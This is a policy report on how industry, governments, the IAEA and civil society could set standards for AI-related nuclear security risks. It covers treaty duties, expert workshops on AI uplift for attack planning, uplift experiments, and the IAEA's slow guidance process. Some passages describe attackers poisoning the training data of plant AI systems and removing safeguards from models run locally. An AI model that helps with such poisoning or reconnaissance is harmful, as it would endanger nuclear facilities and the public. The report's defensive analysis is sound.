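# Setting joint standards for AI-related nuclear security risks: industry, governments, international organisations and civil society

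## What counts as nuclear security, and who can set a standard for it?

Nuclear security is the effort to prevent, detect and respond to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material and the facilities that hold it. A thief or saboteur might use a capable AI model to find weak points and plan an attack, or might tamper with the AI systems that nuclear plants install. No single group can judge both dangers, because AI developers understand their models but rarely know how a given facility guards its uranium, and the operators and officials who do know keep it secret for good reason. Several groups have therefore proposed joint standards, meaning agreed expectations for conduct or performance that industry, governments, international organisations and civil society all help to write. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what "standard" means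 in a field where the law gives nearly all the authority to the state.

### Security, safety and safeguards

The usual definition of nuclear security comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body whose member states agree guidance on the subject. It covers "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve nuclear material, other radioactive material, or related facilities and activities, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025). Theft is the clearest example. States reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database between 1993 and 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts (Environment Africa Magazine, 2026). Almost 55% of the thefts took place during transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. The database also includes radioactive sources from medical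 and industrial equipment, so these totals are weak evidence of how often anyone tried to steal material fit for a bomb.

Nuclear security deals with deliberate acts such as sabotage, while nuclear safety deals with accidents. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down because they could not be cooled. If intruders had wrecked the same generators, the release of radiation might have been much the same, but it would have been a security failure. Intent can be hard to see in software. A program that misreads a sensor may have an accidental bug, which is a safety problem, or an error that somebody planted, which is a security problem.

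IAEA safeguards have a different suspect altogether. They are the inspections and accounting by which the Agency verifies that *states* do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspector who returns to a store of spent fuel and checks that last year's seal is unbroken is doing safeguards work. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 such verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, by the figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In nuclear security the state is the protector, and no international inspectorate visits as of right to see how well it protects. (AI companies use the same word for the measures they build into or around a model to prevent misuse. Those model safeguards have nothing to do with inspectors or seals.)

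### How much protection, and against whom

Four ideas do most of the work in deciding how a facility should protect itself.

The first is a ranking of material by how useful it would be to a bomb-maker. The top rank, Category I, starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by large AI developers, takes these quantities from the main treaty in the field. The last threshold counts only the uranium-235, so a store of uranium enriched to exactly 20% reaches it at 25 kg. "Unirradiated" also covers material that has been in a reactor but gives off no more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre without shielding. Above that level, the radiation partly protects the material from theft, since a few hours beside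 it can deliver a fatal dose, and the treaty lets a state place some highly radioactive fuel one category lower.

Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so their fresh fuel falls well below Category I. The main vulnerability of these reactors is sabotage, so a threat assessment limited to bomb material would leave out most of the world's nuclear plants.

Under the graded approach, protection then increases with the potential harm. For storage during international transport, the treaty requires only controlled access for Category III material, the lowest rank. Category II material requires constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entry points. Category I material requires everything in Category II, plus vetted staff and guards in close contact with a response force.

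Defence in depth means that an attacker must defeat several independent layers of security. These layers detect an intruder, delay him and give responders time to arrive. If responders need eight minutes after the first alarm, they will arrive in time when the doors and vault hold for twelve minutes, but not when the intruder knows a route that takes seven. For this reason, operators keep layouts, delay times and transport schedules confidential, and the Frontier Model Forum concludes that defence in depth depends in part on limiting what attackers can find out.

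Nuclear security measures have to be designed with an attacker in mind. The design basis threat is the set of attacker capabilities that a state requires a facility to be able to defend against, for example a certain number of armed intruders with particular tools and help from one employee. National bodies normally draw it up from intelligence, police and other sources, and Nilsson warns that false data in that process would compromise the result. Those bodies now have to decide whether the attackers have a capable AI model to help them, and what difference it makes. AI developers could help judge what difference it makes, but they would not normally see the design basis threat.

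### Why the state is responsible

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. Its protection requirements covered material in international transport but let each state decide how to protect domestic stores and power plants. In July 2005, the parties adopted an Amendment that closed much of that gap by extending the requirements to facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The Amendment took effect only in May 2016, thirty days after Nicaragua's ratification brought the total to two thirds of the parties. This delay of nearly eleven years is long compared with the life of an AI model.

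Under the treaty, responsibility for a physical protection regime within a state "rests entirely with that State" (text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). One reason is that only the state commands the police, the courts and the intelligence services. Another is that few governments want foreigners to know where their guards stand. The treaty also excludes military material entirely, and it does not require any party to share information that would jeopardise its security.

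Within those limits, each party to the amended Convention must:

- maintain a protection regime against theft and sabotage, with measures to recover missing material and limit the radiological harm from an attack;
- pass laws and regulations, and name a competent authority (the national body, usually a regulator, that is legally responsible for nuclear security) to carry them out;
- make theft, smuggling, sabotage and related acts crimes;
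- cooperate when material goes missing or a credible threat of sabotage appears, which includes warning other states concerned.

Parties must also apply twelve "fundamental principles", among them defence in depth and the graded approach, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Belgium went further when it ratified, declaring that it treats the principles as guidelines that are not in themselves legal obligations (*Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database). Pakistan declared that the Convention gives no state or international organisation a basis for action that impinges on its sovereign rights unless the text specifically provides for it. Even the binding part of the system is therefore loose. The treaty requires a state to have a regime but specifies little about how good the regime must be,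 and it has no provision on AI.

One of the twelve principles gives industry a defined role. The state should make sure that prime responsibility for *implementing* protection rests with licence holders, such as plant operators and shippers. An AI developer holds no nuclear licence, so it has no role in the treaty's scheme, even if millions of people use its model and some of them have an interest in reactors. A government that wanted to give the developer duties would have to use another law.

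The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, an anniversary notice from July 2025, counts 165 parties to the Convention, of which 138 have also joined the Amendment. The other 27 have only the older, narrower duties. Both the notice and the Dutch list give Mongolia, in April 2025, as the most recent to join. Neither Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, nor Egypt, which is building four, is on the Dutch list.

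### Six things called a standard

People in this field use "standard" for texts that differ greatly in how binding they are. When an AI company and a nuclear regulator both say they want a standard, they may have different rows of this table in mind.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty, such as the Convention | States, by negotiation | Yes, the states that join | No inspectorate; parties report their laws and hold review conferences |
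| IAEA guidance | IAEA staff and experts from member states | No, unless a state puts it into law or an agreement | Peer reviewers, if the state invites them |
| National regulation | Legislatures and regulators | Yes, licence holders and others under that law | The regulator's inspectors, with penalties |
| Technical standard | Expert committees at bodies such as the IEC and ISO | Only where a law, regulator or contract demands it | Certifiers, customers or regulators |
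| Industry code | Companies or their association | Only the firms that sign, often merely as a promise | Mostly the firms themselves, sometimes an outside auditor |
| Best-practice guide | Professional bodies and practitioners | No | Usually nobody but the user |

The IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) and ISO (International Organization for Standardization) are the two large international bodies for technical standards, and their members are national committees and national standards organisations. The IAEA publishes its guidance in the Nuclear Security Series, a four-tier set of non-binding publications. The best-known is INFCIRC/225, the Agency's main recommendations on physical protection. The safety frameworks AI developers publish for themselves belong in the industry-code row, except where a law now requires them.

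There is little checking at the treaty level. Parties send their implementing laws to the IAEA's Director General, who circulates them, and meet from time to time to review the treaty. Only 35 states attended the first review conference, in 1992, according to NTI, a non-governmental organisation in Washington. The parties to the amended Convention met in 2022 and are due to meet again in April 2027. National regulation is the only row in the table that provides for routine inspections that can lead to penalties.

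Rules do move between rows, and that gives a voluntary text its best hope of becoming binding. The amended Convention's preamble recognises that there are "internationally formulated" recommendations, which are updated from time to time. A separate UN treaty on nuclear terrorism obliges its parties to make every effort to protect radioactive material, "taking into account" the IAEA's recommendations. Neither phrase turns guidance into law, but both give a regulator a reason to copy it. Treaty provisions also shape national regulations. The Convention restricts imports of nuclear material from states outside it, and the security rules of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, have an appendix listing the parties. The NRC last amended that appendix in December 2018, and in 2023 the list still showed North Macedonia under its former name. A list of AI capabilities written into regulation would go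 out of date faster than a list of countries.

### What each sector brings, and who decides

Industry here means AI developers and nuclear operators, two groups that rarely meet and that each lack the other's knowledge. Developers know what their models can do, how people try to misuse them and which safeguards hold up. Operators know their facilities in detail, including faulty doors and changes of contractor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities, developers struggle to design useful tests or to decide what level of capability should count as dangerous. It argues that nuclear specialists can describe credible scenarios without revealing sensitive details, while developers can explain what the models can and cannot do.

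Governments hold the legal authority and most of the secrets, and only they can compel an unwilling company to take part. International bodies have less power than outsiders tend to assume. The IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires the Agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". But it can bring states together and give a text a standing that no company or single government could. In a speech to the Agency's Board, the EU reaffirmed the IAEA's "central role" in nuclear security worldwide (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026).

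Civil society, meaning research centres, universities and campaign groups, offers expertise from outside vendors and regulators, and is willing to criticise both. These groups are independent to varying degrees. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which published Nilsson's paper, is a non-governmental organisation that the Austrian foreign ministry helped to found. The Canadian government paid for the paper, and Nilsson directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011. These ties do not discredit the work, but few people understand nuclear security, and most of them have worked for, or taken money from, someone whom a joint standard would govern.

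A group can have something to offer without having a say in the outcome. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025, more than 3,000 people registered, 2,757 of them for member states, and the IAEA (2025) reported its highest number yet of representatives from international and non-governmental organisations. These representatives could listen, talk and hold side events, but they could not vote. States also decide on the Agency's multi-year nuclear security plans. The IAEA described in its 2025 report on nuclear security how staff discussed the process and scope of the 2026–2029 plan with member states before sending it to the Board of Governors, which consists of states and approves such plans. The Convention itself is open only to states and to organisations made up of states, such as Euratom, the European nuclear community, which gets no vote beyond those of its members.

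Drafters who consult others remain free to ignore their views. Participants have a real share in the decision if they can propose text, see the evidence behind the draft, and, by refusing to agree, either stop the draft or make the majority answer their objection in writing. By that test, the four sectors share very little of the decision-making in the top three rows of the table, where states and their regulators decide. Company engineers have more influence in IEC and ISO committees, although the formal votes belong to national members and small non-governmental groups often cannot afford to attend years of meetings. All four sectors can take part as equals only in writing codes and guides, which are the least binding texts.

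A binding joint standard would therefore need two stages. The sectors could draft it together as a code or guide, and a regulator could later adopt some of it as law. The state would control the second stage and could change or reject the text, so companies and independent experts would have a real say only during the drafting.

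## Which nuclear security risks does AI raise?

AI can add to nuclear danger in three ways. Somebody could use a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to plan theft or sabotage at a nuclear facility. A government or an armed group could use AI to help develop a nuclear weapon. An attacker could also tamper with AI systems installed at a plant, such as software that monitors a pump for signs of wear. A joint standard would need to involve different people for each risk. For example, an AI developer can make its own model harder to misuse, but it can't secure a pump monitor that another company sold to a plant.

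### Planning an attack on a facility

In July and October 2025, AI developers and nuclear security specialists met online to discuss the misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum held the meetings jointly with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports the results. The group considered only two outcomes, theft of Category I material and sabotage that would release enough radiation to harm people off-site.

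Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into target selection, planning (which includes acquiring the necessary skills) and execution. The participants expected most of the uplift in selection and planning. Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what tools they already had, such as a search engine, gave them.

Their reasoning starts from the openness of the civilian nuclear sector, where operators and regulators have long published a great deal about safety and operations. Any one document is usually harmless, and the volume gave some protection because few attackers could read it all and work out what mattered. A model can quickly combine these scattered pieces without anyone leaking a secret. The Frontier Model Forum adds that openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and go through them by hand. In the earlier example of a vault that holds for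 twelve minutes, the doors and guards would be the same, but the attacker would be more likely to find the seven-minute route.

To carry out an attack at the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still have to get inside, which a model cannot do for him. A model could support a cyber-attack or help to deceive staff, and the 2025 discussions of these risks are out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Neither result shows that a model could reach a reactor's control systems, which operators normally isolate from the internet. But any estimate of how much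 AI helps cyber-attackers is now too low if it is based on the models of October 2025.

Some participants doubted how much of this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because AI developers fund the Forum, which paid for the workshops. The resulting report recommends regular informal contact but assigns most of the responsibility to the nuclear side. There is a decent reason for that, since an attacker can remove the safeguards from a model that he runs on his own computer, but the conclusion also suits the funders.

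### Why material matters more than knowledge

A group that wanted a nuclear explosive would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants and years of work, which in practice only a state can manage, so the group would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. Case Lackner and Kara think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group. They do not rule out a crude device, so they treat access to material as the main bottleneck. A clearer explanation of the physics from an AI system would not help a group get that material.

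In biology, an AI developer can try to stop its model from explaining particular dangerous procedures. But the Frontier Model Forum finds it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own, because what a thief needs to know is mostly about how a particular site is protected. It suggests that testing the defences of facilities may deserve more effort than testing models.

The argument from scarce material does not, however, apply to sabotage, since the radioactive material is already in the reactor. It also has little bearing on the radioactive sources in hospitals and industry, which are far more widespread than bomb material. Case Lackner and Kara left those sources out to keep the project manageable, although the IAEA's definition of nuclear security includes such sources.

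### Helping a weapons programme

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, asked specialists what AI would change at each stage of weapons development, from research to delivery. A US defence agency funded the year-long study, which combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Between 20 and 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries, answered each core question on nuclear weapons.

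The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up simulation, component design and manufacturing for a state that already has engineers, laboratories and good data. It cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and it does not replace the practical skill gained by doing the work. Although the basic science is public, the design details are secret, so a public model has had little relevant material to train on. For non-state groups, the nuclear benefit that Bajema and Zarka single out is better reconnaissance, which is a risk to the security of facilities.

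Many of their interviewees also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. This is less reassuring than it was in 2025. In an exercise described in the same Anthropic system card, teams of biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. Still, everyone on those teams had a doctorate or expertise in AI. In Anthropic's other tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. The expertise gap seems to be narrowing in written plans, at least in biology, but nobody has shown that it is narrowing in the physical work of building a weapon.

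*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines whether AI could help a state develop a nuclear weapon without being caught. This is mainly a problem for IAEA safeguards and intelligence agencies, since terrorist groups do not run covert enrichment programmes. The paper relies on a mathematical model and includes no survey or experiment.

The model has two scores. *P* stands for a state's ability to hide a programme and starts at 20, while *D* stands for the world's ability to find one and starts at 50. *P* rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even excellent advice leaves the physical work to do:

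P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth rate, which AI pushes up. *D* rises in steps, on the grounds that governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. The gap *A* = *P* − *D* then determines the chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4A))

The chance is 98% when the detectors are 10 points ahead, 55% when the two sides are level and 12% when the detectors are 10 points behind. Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes an attempt once every twenty years on average, and they add up the attempts that go undetected over a decade.

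The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years. "Large upgrades" means that *D* gains 32 points instead of 9, starting in the first year, and detection also becomes more precise. In the two right-hand columns, attempts can become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Early doubling time of *P* | Small upgrades | Large upgrades | Small upgrades, bolder states | Large upgrades, bolder states |
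|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection works well if AI progresses at a moderate pace and poorly if it progresses very fast, in which case they would rather restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. But the result for fast progress follows almost directly from the assumptions. Even the large upgrades raise *D* only to 82, while *P* can reach 120, so detection can never catch up once concealment overtakes it after about a year and a half. The attempt rate matters just as much. With one attempt every twenty years and a 10% minimum chance of detection, the left-hand column could not exceed 36% however good AI became.

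The paper calls its index a heuristic and says it is not meant to predict anything, so the 76% is not an estimate of what AI will do. The index does show why the timing of upgrades matters. The paper finds that bringing an upgrade forward by two years can be worth more than doubling its size.

### When the plant's own AI is the target

The VCDNP workshops and the Frontier Model Forum's update both left out AI systems inside nuclear facilities, though such systems are already in use. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in 2026 that nuclear plants already have a lot of AI in their design, safety and operations.

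A machine-learning system that monitors a pump learns from past readings how the pump sounds when it is healthy, and flags departures from that pattern. If an insider alters those readings, the system may treat a dangerous condition as normal. An engineer who checked the program line by line would not find the fault, because it is in the data.

Outputs can also be unreliable without any attacker. Bajema and Zarka stress that a model gives poor results when its training data do not represent the task, and a plant changes whenever somebody replaces a part or alters a procedure. Language models also tend to produce false statements that sound plausible. These safety problems become security problems when an attacker learns where a system tends to fail, or when guards have seen so many false alarms that they stop checking them.

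AI also exposes nuclear plants to attacks through their suppliers. A plant will often buy its AI from a vendor, which may have built the product on another company's model and trained it on data from a third. An attacker who compromises any one of these companies may reach many plants at once. A large trained model is harder to check than a part such as a valve, because no inspection can establish everything the model will do. Case Lackner and Kara also warn that AI could help an attacker pose as a trusted supplier, so the misuse of general-purpose models can add to the supply-chain risk.

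The potential harm depends on what the AI system controls. An altered maintenance forecast is a nuisance if an engineer reviews it, but the same error could be very serious in software that acts on a safety system without review. This is why rules for AI in plants take its function into account. Existing defences, such as separate networks, also limit the harm. In a 2019 intrusion that NDTV describes, malware entered a plant's administrative network but did not affect the systems that ran the plant, which were separate. Small modular reactors, a new generation of smaller plants, may weaken that separation because their designers plan more automation and, in some cases, remote operation.

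Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV that hackers have already attacked nuclear power plants. The two cases in NDTV's report involved ordinary computer systems and predated the current wave of AI. They are good evidence that people attack nuclear computer systems, but only indirect evidence about attacks on AI.

### What AI does for the defenders

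Operators can use the same pattern-finding to protect a site. Anomaly detection software learns the normal activity on a computer network or at a door and alerts staff to anything unusual. Case Lackner and Kara recommend AI tools that spot deceptive emails, and the Frontier Model Forum points to maintenance software that predicts equipment failures. AI also helps the IAEA's limited inspection staff keep up with a growing number of reactors, and Grossi says a human expert always reviews the results.

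Other bodies use AI to find hidden weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches trade and shipping records for illicit purchases, and machine learning that helps the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization tell earthquakes from explosions. They also note that promising tools can go unused for years while agencies validate them and states object on grounds of sovereignty.

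Rare events make anomaly detection difficult. Suppose a site records 100,000 routine events a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The guards then have 100 false alarms to check every day, while a real intrusion may never happen during their careers. Making the software less sensitive would reduce their work but also make it easier to miss a real intrusion. The detector is also an AI system, so someone could corrupt its training data or its supplier.

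### What has anyone measured?

Most of the evidence so far is structured expert judgement, much of it from people who cannot publicly discuss everything they know. The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary.

At least one public experiment has tested whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for such attacks. One group had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, while two began with only the internet. One of the internet groups returned for a second day to revise its plans with the model's help. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

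Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, and they required this for both new and revised plans. By that test, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. On the lowest of the study's averages, experts gave the model-assisted nuclear plans an 8% chance of success, compared with 23% for the radiological ones.

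The nuclear result is mildly reassuring, but only about one kind of crime. Participants played a black-market smuggler who had to acquire material and take it across a border, so the study did not test an attack on a guarded facility, the scenario that most worried the VCDNP group. With about 45 people in each nuclear group, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are still expert opinion, though of a much more disciplined kind.

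The radiological result deserves more attention than it has had in discussions of nuclear security, because it is a measured effect and concerns the radioactive material that the workshops set aside. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest, but this does not help with models whose developers never ran such a test.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Amazon report, found the same pattern in a study with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys Insights ran this study too. The two papers may describe overlapping work, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

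Other developers publish less about nuclear risks. For its o1 model, OpenAI had nine specialists probe for help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and it also used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear topics. By July 2026, the capability tests that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.6 covered only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The weapons tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card are likewise limited to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI had justified the change in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), on the grounds that the necessary expertise is classified and fissile material is hard to get. The company also planned to prioritise nuclear risks over radiological ones because they would be more severe. That ranking is reasonable on severity, but the uplift Amazon found was in the radiological area.

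Governments may know more than is public. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, assesses Anthropic's models for proliferation risk because the information is too sensitive for Anthropic to do this well alone. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether secret results would make them more or less worried.

### Faster versions of old threats, or new ones?

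The VCDNP participants thought AI was more likely to speed up known kinds of attack than to create new ones, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it an accelerant. Attackers' habits support this view. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees observed that most violent groups stick to methods they trust, and that analysts tend to overestimate how original these groups are.

Other experts expect more. The 32 specialists NTI interviewed named risks that included a greater danger of proliferation and terrorism, and new weaknesses in nuclear forces caused by AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for their security. NTI did not seek a consensus, so the list shows the range of concerns but not how many specialists shared each one. Bajema and Zarka themselves think that within five to ten years AI could go from making existing work more efficient to letting proliferators do things they cannot do now.

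Present evidence suggests that the misuse of general-purpose models is better described as accelerating existing threats than as creating new ones. This should still concern regulators. If a model lets a less skilled group produce a plan that once took a capable team, a state's design basis threat may understate the danger, even if the method of attack is decades old.

Using AI inside nuclear plants exposes them to attacks that corrupt what a machine learns. This risk is harder to describe as an old threat made faster. Sabotage and dishonest suppliers are old threats, but these attacks have no close equivalent in a plant that relies on guards, locks and conventional software. Operators add to the exposure each time they install an AI system, even if no attacker ever uses a frontier model.

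## How does the IAEA write security guidance, and can it keep up with AI?

Many regulators start from IAEA guidance when they write rules for guarding a reactor, so it is an obvious place to warn every state at once that a thief or saboteur may now have a capable AI model. But the Agency updates its guidance slowly. Its main text on physical protection dates from 2011, and the next version is due in 2029.

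### Four tiers of guidance

The IAEA set up the Nuclear Security Series in 2006, and the Series now has more than 40 publications, according to Sarah Case Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*. Lackner works at the VCDNP and co-wrote the report on its AI workshops. The publications fall into four tiers, from the most general to the most specific:

- **Fundamentals.** A single publication, NSS 20, sets out what any national nuclear security regime needs.
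- **Recommendations.** NSS 13, better known as INFCIRC/225, covers nuclear material and facilities. NSS 14 covers other radioactive material, and NSS 15 covers material that has slipped out of regulatory control.
- **Implementing Guides.** These explain how a state can put the recommendations into practice, for example against insiders.
- **Technical Guidance.** These are detailed manuals, such as a handbook on designing a physical protection system.

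Computer security guidance shows how the tiers differ. INFCIRC/225 mentions cyber-attacks in only two paragraphs. One Implementing Guide covers computer security across a country's whole nuclear sector, and a Technical Guidance publication describes particular techniques for facilities. The IAEA can therefore add detail without revising INFCIRC/225. Between January 2011 and late 2024, it issued 29 new publications and 7 revisions in the Series but left INFCIRC/225 unchanged.

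### From proposal to publication

A new text begins as a document preparation profile, a proposal of a few pages that explains why states need the text, what it will cover and when it should be ready. An IAEA official called the technical officer writes the profile, and colleagues check it. It then goes to the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, where member states review all drafts for the Nuclear Security Series.

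Once the Committee approves the profile, the technical officer brings in outside experts and holds meetings to write a draft. The Committee reviews the draft and decides whether to send it to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. The technical officer lists every comment in a table, with a note on how the draft deals with it. When the Committee sees the text for the second time, it is supposed to check only whether the officer has handled the comments properly, because any new ideas should have been raised earlier.

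The process has fourteen numbered steps. Security texts skip Step 4, which exists for the Agency's safety standards, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI, 2019), an industry body. The table groups the steps into stages. The shortest times come from the IAEA's internal manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), and the dates for INFCIRC/225 come from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) for the new revision.

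| Stage | Who does the work | Shortest time | Dates for INFCIRC/225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile (Steps 1–3) | IAEA staff, then the Committee | 4.5 months | Approved December 2024 |
| Drafting (Step 5) | IAEA staff and invited experts | 2–12 months | January 2025 to February 2027 |
| First review (Steps 6–7) | IAEA staff, then the Committee | 4 months | March to June 2027 |
| Comments (Step 8) | Member states | 5–7 months | July to October 2027 |
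| Changes and second review (Steps 9–11) | IAEA staff, then the Committee | 5 months | November 2027 to June 2028 |
| Clearance, editing, publication (Steps 12 and 14) | IAEA staff | 5 months | July 2028 to spring 2029 |

The shortest times add up to between 25 and 38 months. The lower figure is based on only two months of drafting, which the manual allows for an addendum, a short addition to an existing publication. The Committee and member states review only the new text, and one addendum can amend several publications. But an addendum still goes through the same reviews, so the Agency's quickest formal route takes just over two years.

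### Who has a say

WNTI's *IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance Committee (NSGC) Meeting 24* describes the Committee as a standing body open to all member states, but in practice most do not attend. The IAEA has about 180 members, and the June 2025 meeting drew 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations, according to a summary of WNTI's *Chair’s report* (2025). Absent members can still send comments at Step 8. Lackner says that any change to INFCIRC/225 needs consensus among all member states, which gives a determined objector considerable power.

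It is less clear who makes the final decision. Under the 2020 manual, the top two tiers of guidance go to the Board of Governors, but a footnote includes a request to confirm that this is necessary. In the schedule for the new INFCIRC/225, only safety texts need Board approval. If that holds, an internal Publications Committee takes the last formal step before editing, and member states influence the text mainly through the Guidance Committee.

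The manual allows only UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations to co-sponsor guidance, which excludes companies, industry associations and campaign groups. Co-sponsors attend the drafting meetings, receive each draft and put their logo on the finished guidance. The profile for INFCIRC/225 suggests Interpol, Europol, the International Maritime Organization and several others as co-sponsors, but none that specialises in AI.

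The nuclear industry contributes through WNTI, which in 2024 asked its members for comments on the profile for NSS 14. The deadline was in early October, two months before the Committee met (WNTI, *NSGC*, 2024). WNTI also keeps Committee drafts for its transport working group, along with tables showing how the IAEA answered each government's comments (WNTI, *Understanding nuclear security guidance*). Companies with this access can learn which arguments worked. Non-governmental groups have fewer regular opportunities to contribute. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) mentions two information exchange meetings that non-governmental organisations attended, in October 2024 and May 2025, but the meetings were meant for sharing experience and avoiding duplication. These groups mostly publish papers and hope that a delegation adopts their wording.

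An AI developer could take part in two ways. A Committee member could propose one of the developer's engineers as an outside expert for Step 5. Alternatively, the developer's government could consult it at Step 8, when each state is expected to gather views at home and send a single combined response, but the developer would then rely on officials to pass its points on. If an observer organisation's direct comments contradict those of a member state, the technical officer must give precedence to the state.

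### The slow revision of INFCIRC/225

A panel of experts wrote the first version of the guidance in 1972. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/225 in 1975 and revised it in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1998 and 2011. The longest gap between those revisions was thirteen years, but Revision 6 will come eighteen years after the last one if it appears on time in 2029.

Drafting accounts for less than half of the current delay. In 2019 the IAEA began to review whether the 2011 text needed changing, and over the next fifteen months or so it held three meetings with more than 100 participants from over 60 states. The Guidance Committee recommended a limited revision in December 2020 but did not approve the profile for another four years. The decision to keep the revision small therefore came almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the states that made it were thinking about other issues, such as inconsistent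 definitions. The final profile lists "emerging threats" and computer security among the topics to consider, but it does not mention AI.

The schedule allows 26 months for drafting, more than twice the longest drafting time in the manual. One reason is that the IAEA is revising all four top-tier publications together, so that they use the same terms and do not contradict each other. A change to a definition in one may require changes to the other three.

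Experts met in April and May 2025 to work on the new INFCIRC/225. According to WNTI's summary, another meeting was planned for August and a larger technical meeting for October. In early 2026, a tracking page kept by GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, still listed the revision at Step 5 (GRS's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*). Drafting is due to end in February 2027 under the official timetable.

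### How advice becomes an obligation

INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself, and Lackner reports that many regulators follow its spirit without copying it word for word. Even so, a change to one paragraph can alter what a country has to do.

Many states refer to INFCIRC/225 in their laws and regulations as the baseline for physical protection. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, use it to define the protection that a buyer must provide for certain material, equipment and technology. It also appears in agreements between governments and in project supply agreements, under which the IAEA helps a country obtain items such as a research reactor or its fuel. A government that wants the fuel has to accept the conditions of the contract, even if it regards the text itself as advice.

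Some of these agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions of INFCIRC/225, so a country could acquire new duties in 2029 without signing anything. Others name a particular revision, so a country could stay with the 2011 text until the parties renegotiate the agreement. Lackner expects the lag to be longer for more ambitious changes, and thinks it could even last until the next revision.

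This explains much of the Committee's caution. A delegate who accepts a new sentence about AI may be accepting a legal duty for their own country, or for a customer that has trouble meeting its existing duties. An eventual sentence on AI would therefore also carry more weight than the word "recommendation" suggests.

### Two views of the new text

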